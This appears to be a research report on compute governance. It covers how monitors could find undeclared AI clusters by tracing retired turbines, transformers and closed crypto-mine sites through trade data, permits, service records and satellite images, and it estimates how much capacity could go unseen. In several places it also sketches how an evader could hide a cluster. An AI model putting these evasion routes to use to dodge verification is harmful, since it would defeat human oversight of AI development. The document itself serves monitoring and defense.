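China began closing its Bitcoin mines in May 2021. Estimates of its share of world mining before then differ. *China's Bitcoin Mining Crackdown Is a Boon for Miners Elsewhere* (Morris, 2021) cites the head of a Chinese blockchain firm, who put it at a third. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) puts it at two-thirds of the energy used.

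These shares give a rough estimate of power. Ostroff and Yu cite a University of Cambridge index that put world Bitcoin mining at about 130 terawatt-hours a year in April 2021, an average of 14,800 MW. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the hashrate, the total computing power devoted to Bitcoin, fell by 38 percent in June. If electricity use fell in proportion, the ban shut down about 5,600 MW, enough for 43 clusters of 130 MW. The other estimates of China's share give about 5,000 to 10,000 MW.

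The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also mapped where the mining went. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the income. The Centre collected country totals from three or four pools, based on their members' internet addresses, and extrapolated to the whole world. These pools covered 32 to 38 percent of the hashrate.

| Country | Share, end of April 2021 | Share, end of August 2021 | Share if the other countries had stayed the same |
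|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 27% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 11% |

The last column shows what each country's share would have been if 38 percent of the world total had disappeared and every other country's mining had stayed the same. Russia's share would have risen to 11 percent even if no machine had moved there. The same effect can explain more than half of the American rise and about half of Kazakhstan's, so an analyst should not read the changes in share as a count of relocated machines. Kazakhstan's share had also been rising before the ban, from 1.4 percent in September 2019 (Fortune, 2021).

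Mining machines left China in large numbers. Vice's *How Bitcoin Mines Were Airlifted From China to the US* reports that Bit Digital, a New York-based company, moved 30,000 of them out by plane, train and boat, and took over a former coal plant in upstate New York. Ostroff and Yu describe a warehouse in Shenzhen where workers cleaned, tested and repaired machines before loading them onto aircraft. The machines break easily if shaken, and the United States charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

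A lawyer for one mining company estimated that at least 2 million machines were still stuck in Sichuan province at the end of 2021, according to Feng's *Chinese bitcoin miner exodus faces hurdles as equipment remains stuck*. The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift* reported that BitRiver, a Russian hosting company, expected 1.5 million machines to need up to 2,500 MW. The lawyer's estimate may be too high, because at that rate the machines in Sichuan alone would need about 3,300 MW, more than half of what the ban seems to have shut down.

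All of these accounts are about computers, and none describes a transformer leaving China. There are good reasons to think that most transformers stayed. Miners were already used to moving without their power equipment. Caixin Global's *The Workers Behind Sichuan's Bitcoin Farm* (2021) describes how a reporter followed trucks carrying machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan in early May 2021 for the rainy season, when hydropower was plentiful. The reporter arrived at a group of mines beside an existing substation. Kevin Zhang of the mining firm Foundry also told Morris that transformers were in very short supply abroad and that new power infrastructure would take six to nine months to build, which suggests that Chinese miners were not bringing their own transformers.

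Even so, some transformers must have been sold. Cryptonewz's *Here's What China's Bitcoin Mining Crackdown 2.0 Looks Like* reports that Zhang also said the authorities had ordered miners to remove their infrastructure as well as their machines. The most likely buyers were other Chinese companies, whose purchases would not appear in trade data. Kazakhstan is the most plausible foreign destination because it also uses 50 Hz and shares several of China's standard voltages. A monitor could compare China's transformer exports with Kazakhstan's imports for 2021, but would still need the import files to tell used transformers from new ones.

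### Mining that continued under the ban

In the Cambridge data, China's share of mining fell to zero in July and August 2021 and rose above 20 percent in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so much hidden capacity in a month. Many had probably kept running and hidden their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), which give a computer an internet address somewhere else. The data also showed substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of hardly any.

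Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share of Bitcoin mining at 21 percent in data to January 2022. That would be about 3,100 MW if Bitcoin mining's worldwide electricity use had returned to its April 2021 level. Mining continued in China four years later despite the ban. Blockspace's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* estimated that closures in December 2025 took 1,300 to 1,630 MW offline in the region, and Zhang thought the total might be as high as 2,000 MW with related infrastructure. Many operators had shut down voluntarily after officials investigated people advertising their mines on social media.

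The experience with hidden crypto mining suggests that undeclared AI clusters may be hard to find by their electricity use, though the comparison has limits. The Cambridge researchers think that hidden miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity, and that favoritism by local officials protected some of them. A large AI cluster would be harder to split across small sites. But it would not need to connect to a mining pool, so monitors would have no equivalent of the pool data that Cambridge used.

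### Closures in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan cut miners off from its grid in January 2022, after power shortages and mass protests. *It's a mess* (Bisenov and Tobin, 2022) cites official figures of about 700 MW for registered miners and more than double that for unregistered ones. Bisenov and Tobin could not confirm either number. The Pulitzer Center's article gives more than 600 MW for registered miners and cites a minister who put unregistered mining at over 1,000 MW at its peak. The closures therefore affected roughly 1,600 to 2,100 MW, or more.

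Qazaqstan Monitor's *Bitcoin Miners Have Moved 30% of Their Equipment Out of Kazakhstan* (2022) reported that licensed companies had taken about 30 percent of their equipment out of the country by March 2022. One French company trucked its machines to Siberia, and its co-founder said that customs had seized many other miners' machines on the way to Russia. Reports conflict about the largest move. Forkast reported that BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan, was relocating to North America, while Bisenov and Tobin wrote that it had abandoned the machines.

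The evidence about power equipment is better for Kazakhstan than for China, and it suggests that much of the equipment stayed. The mining company BTC.kz had shipped in huge transformers and kilometers of high-voltage cable. When a reporter visited in late 2022, workers were boxing up its computers for their foreign owners, but electrical equipment was rusting in place across the region. A buyer with a power supply could have put some of it back into use.

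One unregistered mine was allegedly inside a ferroalloy plant, where an activist noticed that the plant used at least three times as much electricity as it should have. The company denied having a mine. A worker at the site told the reporter that the plant had had one, but the equipment had gone elsewhere a few months earlier. Comparing a factory's electricity use with its output could also expose a hidden AI cluster, but only while the equipment is still there.

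### Four checks on a closed site

| Check | Where to look | What could mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Is the connection still live? | The grid operator's connection agreement; a thermal image of the substation | A live connection may supply only lighting and heating |
| Is the equipment still there? | A site visit; nameplates; auction invoices | The computers may be gone and the transformers still in place |
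| Has the owner changed? | Land and company registers; court files | Announced sales can fail, and buyers may acquire shares instead of the site |
| Has the load returned? | Hourly meter readings; fuel deliveries if the site has generators | The site may simply be mining again |

An idle site can still be ready for use. Bisenov and Tobin visited a BTC.kz complex that had been shut for five months and was drawing 1 percent of its normal electricity, but its equipment was connected and staff were looking after it. For a 35 MW mine, 1 percent would be 350 kilowatts, and an analyst could see a figure that low and assume the site was defunct. A transformer gives off heat whenever it is energized, even with no load, so a thermal image can show whether a substation is live. The grid operator should know whether anyone is still paying to reserve the site's full capacity.

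A news search is not enough to establish who owns a site. In December 2023, China Green Agriculture announced that it would buy the Texas mining business of Poolin, a Chinese mining company, for $49 million. The buyer's annual report for fiscal 2024 still called the deal pending, but ownership never transferred, according to TheEnergyMag's *Poolin Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale of Texas Bitcoin Mining* (2026). A real change of control can also be hard to detect. The data center developer AiOnX is paying $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to convert its mines to AI, according to Amir's *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (2026), but the land registers may continue to show the same owner for every site.

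A site's use does not always change when it is sold. For example, Applied Digital sold a 200 MW crypto-mining site in Garden City, Texas, to Marathon for $97.3 million, but Marathon was already a major customer there, according to Lowenstein, the law firm that handled the sale.

If the load has returned, the monitor still has to work out what is using the power. Constant demand does not prove that a site is running AI, since the 35 MW mine in Ekibastuz also ran around the clock. Regular gaps in demand are more informative. The 150 MW mine in Ekibastuz later ran only at night and on weekends, a pattern that would suit few AI customers.

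If the owner says the site is mining, an inspector can ask for its mining-pool records. Recent machines use about 20 joules per trillion calculations, so 100 MW of them should produce about 5 million trillion calculations per second. Machines from around 2020 use closer to 30 joules and would produce a third less. If the records show a much lower rate than the machine models and meter readings imply, something else is using the electricity. The records may include machines at other sites, so the inspector should also count the machines in the halls and look for new liquid-cooling pipes.

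## Searching the records that follow the machine

Many second-hand machines never appear in trade data in a usable form, but each one left a known site at some point. A monitor can therefore start with equipment that is going out of service and trace where it goes. The search starts with lists of retired plants, moves to the records of manufacturers, importers and hauliers, and ends with permits and images for the site where the machine may be running again.

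### Lists of retired plants

The United States publishes an unusually detailed list of generators. EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) includes those retired since 2002, and operators supply the information in compulsory surveys. According to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026), more than 6,700 operators must file the annual survey, which covers over 30,000 generators. In an average month, about 508 of these operators also file because a generator is about to start up, retire or change.

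The surveys collect each generator's type, capacity, fuel and dates, but not its serial number or where it went after retirement. They cover only grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW, which excludes gas generators at a crypto mine beside an oil well and turbines that supply an off-grid data center. EIA relies on operators to come forward, or finds them through industry publications and data services.

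Planned retirements are a poor guide to how much equipment will come onto the market. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) reports that American owners planned to retire 12,300 MW in 2025 but retired only 4,600 MW. They planned to retire nearly 11,000 MW in 2026, more than half of it coal. Catalyst Cooperative's *core_eia860m__changelog_generators*, a cleaned version of EIA's monthly generator data, records only the changes in each generator's data, so an analyst doesn't have to compare the monthly files to find units whose retirement dates have moved.

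For other countries, Global Energy Monitor's *Global Oil and Gas Plant Tracker* (2026) is a good starting point. The group's researchers compile it from government data, company reports and news, and update it twice a year. The main list covers units of at least 50 MW, or 20 MW in the European Union and Britain, so in most countries a single 48 MW converted aircraft engine would be too small to appear on it, but a separate list covers smaller units. The tracker leaves out plants that retired before 2020, although their turbines may still be in a warehouse.

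Global Energy Monitor's tracker lists a plant as "mothballed" if it is disused but still standing, so a monitor can infer that the equipment was there at the last update. "Retired" is less informative because it covers plants that owners have decommissioned or dismantled as well as plants destroyed in war. The turbine at a retired plant may be intact, sold or wrecked.

The tracker added a column for manufacturer and model in 2024, but its researchers first filled it in for gas turbines at plants that were planned or under construction. Two-thirds of the projects in development still have no named manufacturer. Some of their developers could be planning to use second-hand turbines, so a monitor might ask them as well as the owners of retired plants.

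### Serial numbers and service records

A monitor needs a machine's serial number to follow it out of a retired plant. The number should be on the nameplate and in the former owner's maintenance log and insurance file. The manufacturer also has it on record, along with the first buyer's name, the original specification and the major repairs its own engineers carried out.

Manufacturers often have detailed information about individual large turbines. Many owners have long service contracts, and some send live operating data to the manufacturer's monitoring center. If the data stop, the manufacturer knows when they stopped and the turbine's last site. If somebody later orders blades or control software for the same serial number, the order should show the new customer and perhaps a new address.

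These records are weaker for old machines and for models that independent workshops can maintain. A turbine might change hands twice without the manufacturer hearing of it. In those cases the workshops hold the best records, since they need the serial number to work out which parts fit and how much life those parts have left. A monitor would have to ask several firms about each missing turbine, and would need legal authority because customers' operating data are confidential.

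Sales records may identify who owns a machine without showing where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15 percent of the chips. The gap is partly due to Epoch AI looking only for large sites. Even so, a monitor who knows the name of a turbine's owner may still have dozens of possible sites to check.

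### Import rules for used machinery

Some countries require a license or an inspection to import used machinery. The resulting records can show that a machine is second-hand when its tariff code does not.

| Country | Main rule for used power equipment | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| China | Import license for listed types of used machinery, including generators | Ministry of Commerce; customs |
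| India | Import authorization for diesel generating sets; most other used machinery needs only an engineer's report | Trade directorate; customs; the engineer |
| Vietnam | Normally no more than ten years old, and for use in production in Vietnam | Customs; the inspection company |
| Indonesia | Import approval and a surveyor's inspection before shipment, for listed goods | Trade ministry; the surveyor |

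China renews its list every year. The current edition, China's Ministry of Commerce's *进口许可证管理货物目录（2026 年）* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. China Briefing's *Import License Catalogue 2025 vs 2026 Comparison* (2026) describes its power category as generators and welding machines. A gas turbine or transformer imported on its own may need no license, so an analyst should check its full Chinese tariff code against the list. In its notification to the WTO (2024), China justifies the licensing as a way to conserve natural resources.

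Vietnam's rule covers HS chapters 84 and 85, which include turbines, generators and transformers. The inspection certificate gives the year of manufacture. The ministry responsible for technology can admit an older machine if it reaches at least 85 percent of its design capacity and uses no more than 15 percent extra energy or materials. An application for that exception would be especially useful to a monitor because it must include measured performance.

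Indonesia has rewritten its import rules several times since 2021, so an analyst should look up the version in force when the machine arrived. India has a separate rule for diesel sets, so a used diesel plant there should leave a better record than a used gas turbine.

None of these governments designed its rules to find data centers, and none routinely publishes the individual files. The rules also do not identify a used machine that an importer has declared as new. But surveyors often inspect a machine in the country it is leaving, and the large inspection companies work internationally. If the importing country's government refused to help, a monitor could therefore ask for a copy of the inspection report in another country. This method does not work for the United States, where much of the known demand is, because it has no comparable license for used generators.

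### Bills of lading and xAI's Chinese transformers

A bill of lading names the sender and receiver of a shipment and describes the goods in words. US customs releases much of this information, but only for cargo that arrives by sea, and commercial firms sell searchable copies. Importers can ask customs to withhold their names from the published data, though customs still has the full record. Most other countries publish much less.

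*Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, a news report by Oligarch Watch (2025), shows what these records can reveal. It identified at least eight shipments of transformers from China to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate that manages the company's data center in Memphis. Oligarch Watch announced the article on 25 November 2025, and the newsletter Popular Information later reprinted it.

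The shipments began in October 2024 and came to 2,218 tonnes in 1,069 packages. Their bills of lading, compiled by the trade-data service Datamyne, described three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil. A search for "xAI" among the receivers would have missed these shipments, so the crucial step was connecting CTC Property with the data center. Property and company registers are the usual places to look for such a connection.

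The weight shows that the purchase was large, but not exactly how large. The average package weighed about 2 tonnes, while a 2.5 MVA transformer full of oil weighs around 6. Many packages probably held radiators, bushings and other parts, so the number of transformers must be far below 1,069. Oligarch Watch gives two ranges of ratings, from 650 to 10,000 kilovolt-amperes and above 10,000. These match the limits of tariff codes 8504.22 and 8504.23, so they probably come from the customs description rather than the nameplates.

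Small transformers weigh about 2.4 tonnes per MVA and very large ones about 1 tonne per MVA, which would put the total capacity at roughly 900 to 2,200 MVA. The Memphis site was due to receive 300 MW from the grid, which would require about 333 MVA of transformers at each stage. Three stages would need 1,000 MVA, near the lower end of the range. Some of the equipment may also have been for other xAI buildings.

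Used transformers from American utilities would not have appeared in this search, because a domestic sale creates no customs record. The trucking company would have a bill of lading, but no public database collects those. The seller would have a disposal record, and a refurbisher would have test certificates with serial numbers. If xAI had imported used transformers by sea, the search would have found them, though the description might not have included their age.

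Even some of xAI's new transformers could be missing from the import records, because xAI also bought from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean company that builds some components in the United States. An analyst should not assume the eight shipments are the data center's whole supply.

### Road permits, air permits and dealers' listings

Loads above a certain size or weight need a road permit. On American interstate highways the normal limit is 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) including the truck, which leaves roughly 20 tonnes for cargo, less than a large turbine or substation transformer weighs. The permit lists the haulier, weight, dates and route, and often describes the load.

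Each American state issues its own permits, so a transformer that crosses four states should leave four records. Few authorities publish these records in searchable form, and some may not keep them for long. Smaller equipment travels without a permit. Three 2.5 MVA transformers fit on one ordinary truck, and an LM2500 turbine without its generator weighs less than 5 tonnes. The haulier's delivery papers are the best substitute for permit records on these smaller loads.

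Air permits are more useful at the destination. They usually give the address, the owner, and the number and size of the engines or turbines. According to Epoch AI, most American data centers need an air permit because they have diesel backup generators. Epoch AI has often used backup capacity to estimate a site's peak load, but this works less well for the largest AI data centers, many of which now have much less backup capacity than load.

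A regulator's exemption can mean there is no air permit to search, as it did for the turbines at Southaven, and some operators start without a permit. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reports that a thermal drone found dozens of unpermitted gas generators running at DataOne, an AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The site had more than 60 of them, each the size of a tractor-trailer. Gas suppliers' records could help in these cases, since generators of that size need a steady supply of fuel.

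Dealers' listings can show where a machine is between two sites. A good listing gives the model, year, running hours, frequency and location, and its photographs sometimes show the nameplate. But several brokers may advertise the same turbine, and many sales never reach a public listing. A monitor should save each page when it first appears. If the page later disappears, the monitor should ask the broker who bought the machine, though the owner may have withdrawn it from sale.

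### What images add

Satellite images help most when an analyst already has an address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two data centers in detail. It uses images of one, a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, to check the developer's construction dates.

The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in late August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Substations and cooling normally come after the roof and walls. An analyst who trusted the announcement might therefore have looked for transformer deliveries several months too early, found none, and wrongly concluded that Khazna had bought them locally.

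Satellite images of the Ajman site can also mislead, because a utility's power station stands beside it and the equipment there may be unrelated to the data center. Substations in hot countries are often indoors, where satellites cannot see the transformers.

The other case is Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it also had a capacity of 150 MW. The utility's announcement gave the same figure. This method worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation nearby. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW.

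A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 gas turbines at Colossus, down from 35 in that spring's aerial survey. xAI then had permission to run 15, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that the company was complying. A monitor following machines would also want to know where the other turbines, at least 23, had gone.

Epoch AI's catalogue is the obvious list to check a suspicious destination against. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 American sites, and the catalogue has since grown to 96 sites with about 19,600 MW of total power capacity. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. A match probably explains why a turbine is there, but the lack of one means little, since about half of all AI computing is at sites outside the catalogue.

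A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a monitor can more easily afford to check a shortlist than a whole country. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal-imaging satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details of about 3.5 meters. That should be enough to detect heat from a substation or a row of turbines, but probably not to identify the equipment's model.

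Drones get closer but need more preparation. In Gillies's *Inside the reporting*, Floodlight reporter Evan Simon describes getting a pilot's license, checking airspace rules and finding a neighbor who would let him take off from her yard. Three experts reviewed the images before Floodlight published a count of running turbines. A monitor without access to the country would struggle to do any of this. Even with drone images, a monitor still has to get the serial number from the nameplate or a document.

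### An invented example: ten retired turbines

Suppose a national register lists ten gas turbines, totalling 530 MW, that retired in the past three years. The machines and the evidence in this table are invented.

| Turbine | Evidence so far | Status | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 85 MW | Scrapyard's photographs of the cut rotor, with serial number | Scrapped | Compare the scrap weight with the manufacturer's figure |
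| B, 85 MW | Same scrap invoice as A, but the weight covers only one turbine | Unknown | Search road permits from the old plant; inspect the turbine hall |
| C, 48 MW | Inspector saw it at the old plant last month | Stored | Ask the owner for notice before any move |
| D, 48 MW | Three-month-old dealer's listing | Stored | Ask for a dated photograph of the nameplate |
| E, 25 MW | Serial number in a paper mill's air permit; inspector saw it running there | Resold at home | Compare the mill's electricity use with its output |
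| F, 25 MW | Road permit to a rental company's depot | Resold at home | Get the rental company's list of current customers |
| G, 120 MW | Same serial number in the export file and a foreign utility's asset list | Exported | Ask the foreign grid operator whether it is running |
| H, 30 MW | Export declaration, but no matching import | Exported | Ask the other country about transit and temporary admission |
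| I, 48 MW | Dealer's listing that disappeared | Unknown | Ask the broker, manufacturer and workshops about the serial number |
| J, 16 MW | Owner went bankrupt | Unknown | Get the auction invoice from the court file |

Three turbines with a combined capacity of 149 MW are unaccounted for. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they could power nearly 115,000 H100s. But one of them, turbine B, is a heavy industrial turbine whose owner probably sent it for scrap and kept poor records. If an inspection confirmed that it was scrapped, only 64 MW would remain unaccounted for.

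The status column overstates the certainty of some of the other answers. D may have sold since the dealer listed it, F could be at any customer's site, and H may never have reached its declared destination. Good evidence of present location or destruction exists only for A, C, E and G, which total 278 MW. The remaining units, which total 252 MW, need further tracing.

Machine I is the best place to start because a 48 MW aeroderivative is easy to move and suits a data center, and one call to the broker might identify the buyer. Machine D comes next for the same reason. A monitor who started with the largest unknown machine would spend the first week on machine B.

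### False alarms

Most second-hand buyers are utilities, factories, rental firms and lawful data centers, and their purchases are growing. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group that favors domestic industry, reports that American imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025. Chinese equipment is not unusual either, since China supplies over half of American imports of low-voltage transformers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025).

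Suppose that buyers make 1,000 second-hand purchases in a year, two of them for undeclared clusters, and that a check flags 90 percent of the purchases for undeclared clusters but also 10 percent of the others. It would flag about 102 purchases, and the chance that any one of them was for an undeclared cluster would be less than 2 percent.

A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged purchases, would raise that chance to 14 percent, and a third would raise it to 59 percent. These numbers are invented, and the improvement depends on the checks being independent. A manufacturer's service record and a thermal image would be a better pair than an import record and a bill of lading, which are not independent if both come from the same false description.

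High power use has many ordinary explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and crypto mines can also use large amounts of power around the clock. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, according to Scher and Thiergart.

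Before asking for an inspection, a monitor should give the buyer a chance to explain the purchase. A utility can show the turbine on its grid, and a factory can show what it produces. This will clear most buyers quickly and avoid publicly accusing, for example, a hospital that bought a used generator. Baker and colleagues think that satellite images and open sources would be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspections of second-hand equipment can be short, since checking the nameplate and what the machine supplies would usually be enough.

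### Possible remedies

The cheapest improvement would be to add two questions to existing retirement surveys, asking for the machine's serial number and who took it. In the United States, the EIA already contacts the operators, and only a few hundred report in a typical month. The answers could stay confidential. They would cover domestic sales, which trade data cannot, but would not trace a machine past its first buyer. Generators that never had a grid connection would still be missing.

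Customs could also add a mark for used goods to import and export declarations. The mark would be a separate field, so it would not need a new tariff code and could start before or after HS 2028. A machine should count as used if it has been in service, because running hours are easier to check than wear or "like new" condition. The mark would add little to the cost of each declaration, but every participating country would have to change its customs software and train its officers. Importers would sometimes answer wrongly, so the mark would be most useful if the exporting country collected it as well.

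A registry of large machines would do much more. It would record each machine's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. New turbines would be easy to add at the factory, since by Noble's count manufacturers took orders for only 846 in 2025. Finding the owners of existing machines would take far longer. The registry should probably exclude all but the largest transformers, because the United States alone has hundreds of thousands of medium-sized ones. Access would have to be limited, since a public map of the largest transformers would help anyone planning to attack the grid.

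Manufacturers and workshops could report only when a machine appears at a new address or under a new owner. This seems the best first step for turbines, since relatively few firms service the large ones, and those firms already record serial numbers. A monitor would not need operating data, which customers would object to sharing. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check small samples of chip sales records instead of complete records, and the same approach would suit service reports.

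All four remedies depend on governments. A state that was hiding a cluster could falsify its own registry and tell domestic workshops not to report. It would have less control over a foreign manufacturer, an inspection company abroad or the customs office of the country that exported the machine. An agreement should therefore require reports from both ends of each transfer, with the foreign records going directly to the monitor. If a machine was built, used, overhauled and resold inside the same uncooperative state, there may be no foreign record, and the monitor would have to rely on images, intelligence or an inspection.

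## Estimating how much capacity could go unseen

A monitor who searches all these records will still lose track of some machines, so it helps to know roughly how much capacity they could add up to. Nobody seems to have published an estimate. A monitor can make one by starting with the equipment that leaves service in a year and removing whatever could not supply a hidden cluster:

unseen capacity = capacity leaving service × usable share × share for sale × share that fits × unrecorded share

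Capacity leaving service is the number of megawatts that owners retire, return to a rental firm or remove from aircraft in a year. The usable share is the part that a workshop could restore to steady running at a reasonable cost. The share for sale excludes machines that the owner scraps, keeps for parts or has already promised to someone. The share that fits covers machines that a buyer could move, with a suitable size, fuel and frequency. The unrecorded share is the part whose new site doesn't appear in any record the monitor can get, including trade data, permits, service files and images.

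The result measures how much equipment has dropped out of view, not how much computing is hidden. Most of that equipment is probably running in factories, hospitals and lawful data centers.

### How much equipment leaves service

Owners of oil and gas plants retired about 52,000 MW worldwide between 2020 and early 2024, or 13,000 MW a year, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Oil and gas plants need to be retired five times faster* (2024). Another 80,000 MW had an announced retirement date of 2035 or earlier, or nearly 7,000 MW a year. Retirements have probably slowed since 2024, because the turbine shortage gives owners a reason to keep old plants running.

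U.S. owners retired 7,500 MW of generating capacity of all types in 2024, according to EIA's *Planned retirements of U.S. coal-fired electric-generating capacity to increase in 2025* (2025). Retirements fell to 4,600 MW in 2025. Coal made up 2,600 MW of that, so gas retirements were at most 2,000 MW, below the 2,600 MW planned. Reuters' *US power plants may avert retirement in 2026, EIA says* (2026) notes that the delayed retirements included peakers, plants that run only when demand is highest. Second-hand buyers would particularly want these because they often have gas turbines with few running hours.

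American owners planned to retire 4,600 MW of gas capacity in 2026. According to the EIA, steam turbines make up 76 percent of it. These need a boiler and are hard to move. Nearly all of the remaining 1,100 MW or so seems to come from seven 150 MW units at the Elwood plant in Illinois. These retirements will therefore release hardly any turbines of the 15 to 50 MW size that data centers have been buying second-hand.

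I have left mothballed plants out of the estimate until their owners retire them, because they are a reserve rather than a yearly flow. Global Energy Monitor's *Gas Plants by Country (MW)* (2022) lists 1,546 MW of mothballed gas plants in Germany, 1,300 MW in Japan, 685 MW in Russia and 508 MW in Italy. The total is about 4,000 MW, or 1.6 percent of those countries' operating gas capacity. Owners have been restarting mothballed machines since these figures were compiled in August 2022, so the reserve may now be smaller.

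Workshops that convert aircraft engines are a growing source. ProEnergy's 75 units since 2020 average 12 or 13 a year, or about 600 MW annually. Its orders are rising faster. ProEnergy's *Manufactured Equipment* lists 150 units booked, compared with 127 built, in assembly or on order in November 2025. Crusoe's 13 turbines account for more than half of the increase.

A second converter could soon overtake ProEnergy. FTAI Aviation (2026), an American company that leases and maintains aircraft engines, plans to produce 100 power turbines in 2027 from the CFM56, an engine used on the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Each can produce up to 25 MW, according to Boursorama's *FTAI : entre résultats contrastés et rachats d'actions doublés, le marché va trancher* (2026), so 100 a year would add up to 2,500 MW. Boursorama also reports that customers have contracted for more than 100 units for delivery over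 2027 and 2028, so 50 units, or up to 1,250 MW, seems a safer figure for 2027.

There seems to be no published total for the world's rental fleets. APR Energy has over 1,100 MW and Solaris had about 600 MW in 2025, but both have supplied xAI, so some of their machines may be among the 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. To avoid counting any machines twice, the high estimate below includes only the 1,775 MW due to leave Southaven by July 2027.

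### Low, middle and high estimates

The table gives the low, middle and high values of each term, in that order, for around 2027. The low value for retired plants assumes that retirements worldwide have fallen by the same proportion as in the United States. All the shares are assumptions.

| Term | Retired gas plants | Converted engines and returned rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity leaving service, MW a year | 8,000 / 13,000 / 13,000 | 600 / 1,850 / 4,900 |
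| Usable share (assumed) | 30% / 50% / 70% | 100% in all three |
| Share for sale (assumed) | 20% / 40% / 60% | 10% / 30% / 50% |
| Share that fits (assumed) | 10% / 20% / 30% | 100% in all three |
| Unrecorded share (assumed) | 2% / 10% / 30% | 1% / 5% / 15% |
| Unseen capacity, MW a year | 1 / 52 / 491 | 0.6 / 28 / 368 |

The totals are about 2 MW a year in the low case, 80 MW in the middle case and 860 MW in the high case.

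Some of the assumptions have a little evidence behind them. Gas-fired steam turbines are 37 years old on average worldwide, weighted by capacity, so it would be optimistic to expect most retired equipment to be worth restoring. About a quarter of the gas capacity due to retire in the United States in 2026 is not steam, which suggests the share that fits is near the middle value. The assumed share for sale is low for converted engines because customers have already ordered so many of them. Their assumed unrecorded share is also lower because only a few firms convert engines, and each knows its customers. The unrecorded share for retired plants is a guess.

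The extremes of 2 and 860 MW a year are unlikely, because all five terms would have to be at their lowest or highest together. If the errors in the terms are independent, a standard way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each error, add the squares of the logarithms and take the square root of the sum. That gives a range of roughly 10 to 300 MW a year, which I trust more than the wider range.

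The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Term changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity leaving service | 41 MW | 126 MW |
| Usable share | 59 MW | 101 MW |
| Share for sale | 35 MW | 124 MW |
| Share that fits | 54 MW | 106 MW |
| Unrecorded share | 16 MW | 239 MW |

The unrecorded share changes the result most, by a factor of 15, while no other term changes it by more than a factor of four. This is partly because I gave it the widest range, but it does seem to be the least certain of the five terms. A monitor can also do more about it than about the others. If workshops reported machines that appeared at new sites, and this brought the unrecorded share down to its low value, the middle estimate would fall to 16 MW a year, or about one small turbine.

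A monitor could also measure this share instead of guessing it. It could pick 50 retired machines at random and try to trace each one. If it could not trace five of them, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 percent. That would narrow the range considerably. The sample should come from several countries, because a share measured in the United States would be a poor guide to the share in a country that publishes no list of retired plants.

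The estimate is probably too low in some respects. It leaves out second-hand piston engines, for which no count of retirements seems to exist, and machines that have sat in warehouses for years. It also assumes that an evader's purchases would go unrecorded only as often as ordinary sales, though an evader would have a reason to prefer sellers with poor records. Finally, it covers only clusters that generate their own electricity, and a cluster that takes over a closed crypto mine's grid connection may not need a turbine.

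### Machines for three sizes of cluster

A 10 MW cluster is about the smallest that satellite search can reliably find, and one 14.5 MW turbine can supply it. A 130 MW cluster with 100,000 H100s needs three 48 MW turbines or nine 14.5 MW turbines. A 1 GW cluster needs 21 of the larger turbines or 69 of the smaller ones.

Some of these counts leave almost no margin. Nine small turbines produce 130.5 MW under standard conditions, but gas turbines lose power in hot weather. If heat reduced their output by 10 percent, the 130 MW cluster would need four large turbines or ten small ones, and the 1 GW cluster would need 24 large ones.

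Machines also break down and need maintenance. If each is available 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, three 48 MW machines would all be available only 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With a fourth machine, at least three would be available 98.6 percent of the time, and with a fifth, 99.9 percent. The table shows how many machines each cluster needs to have full power at least 99 percent of the time. The last column assumes that the evader gets every unseen machine in the middle estimate.

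| Cluster | Machines without spares | Machines for full power 99% of the time | Total rating with spares | Time to collect at 80 MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | One of 14.5 MW | Two | 29 MW | About 4 months |
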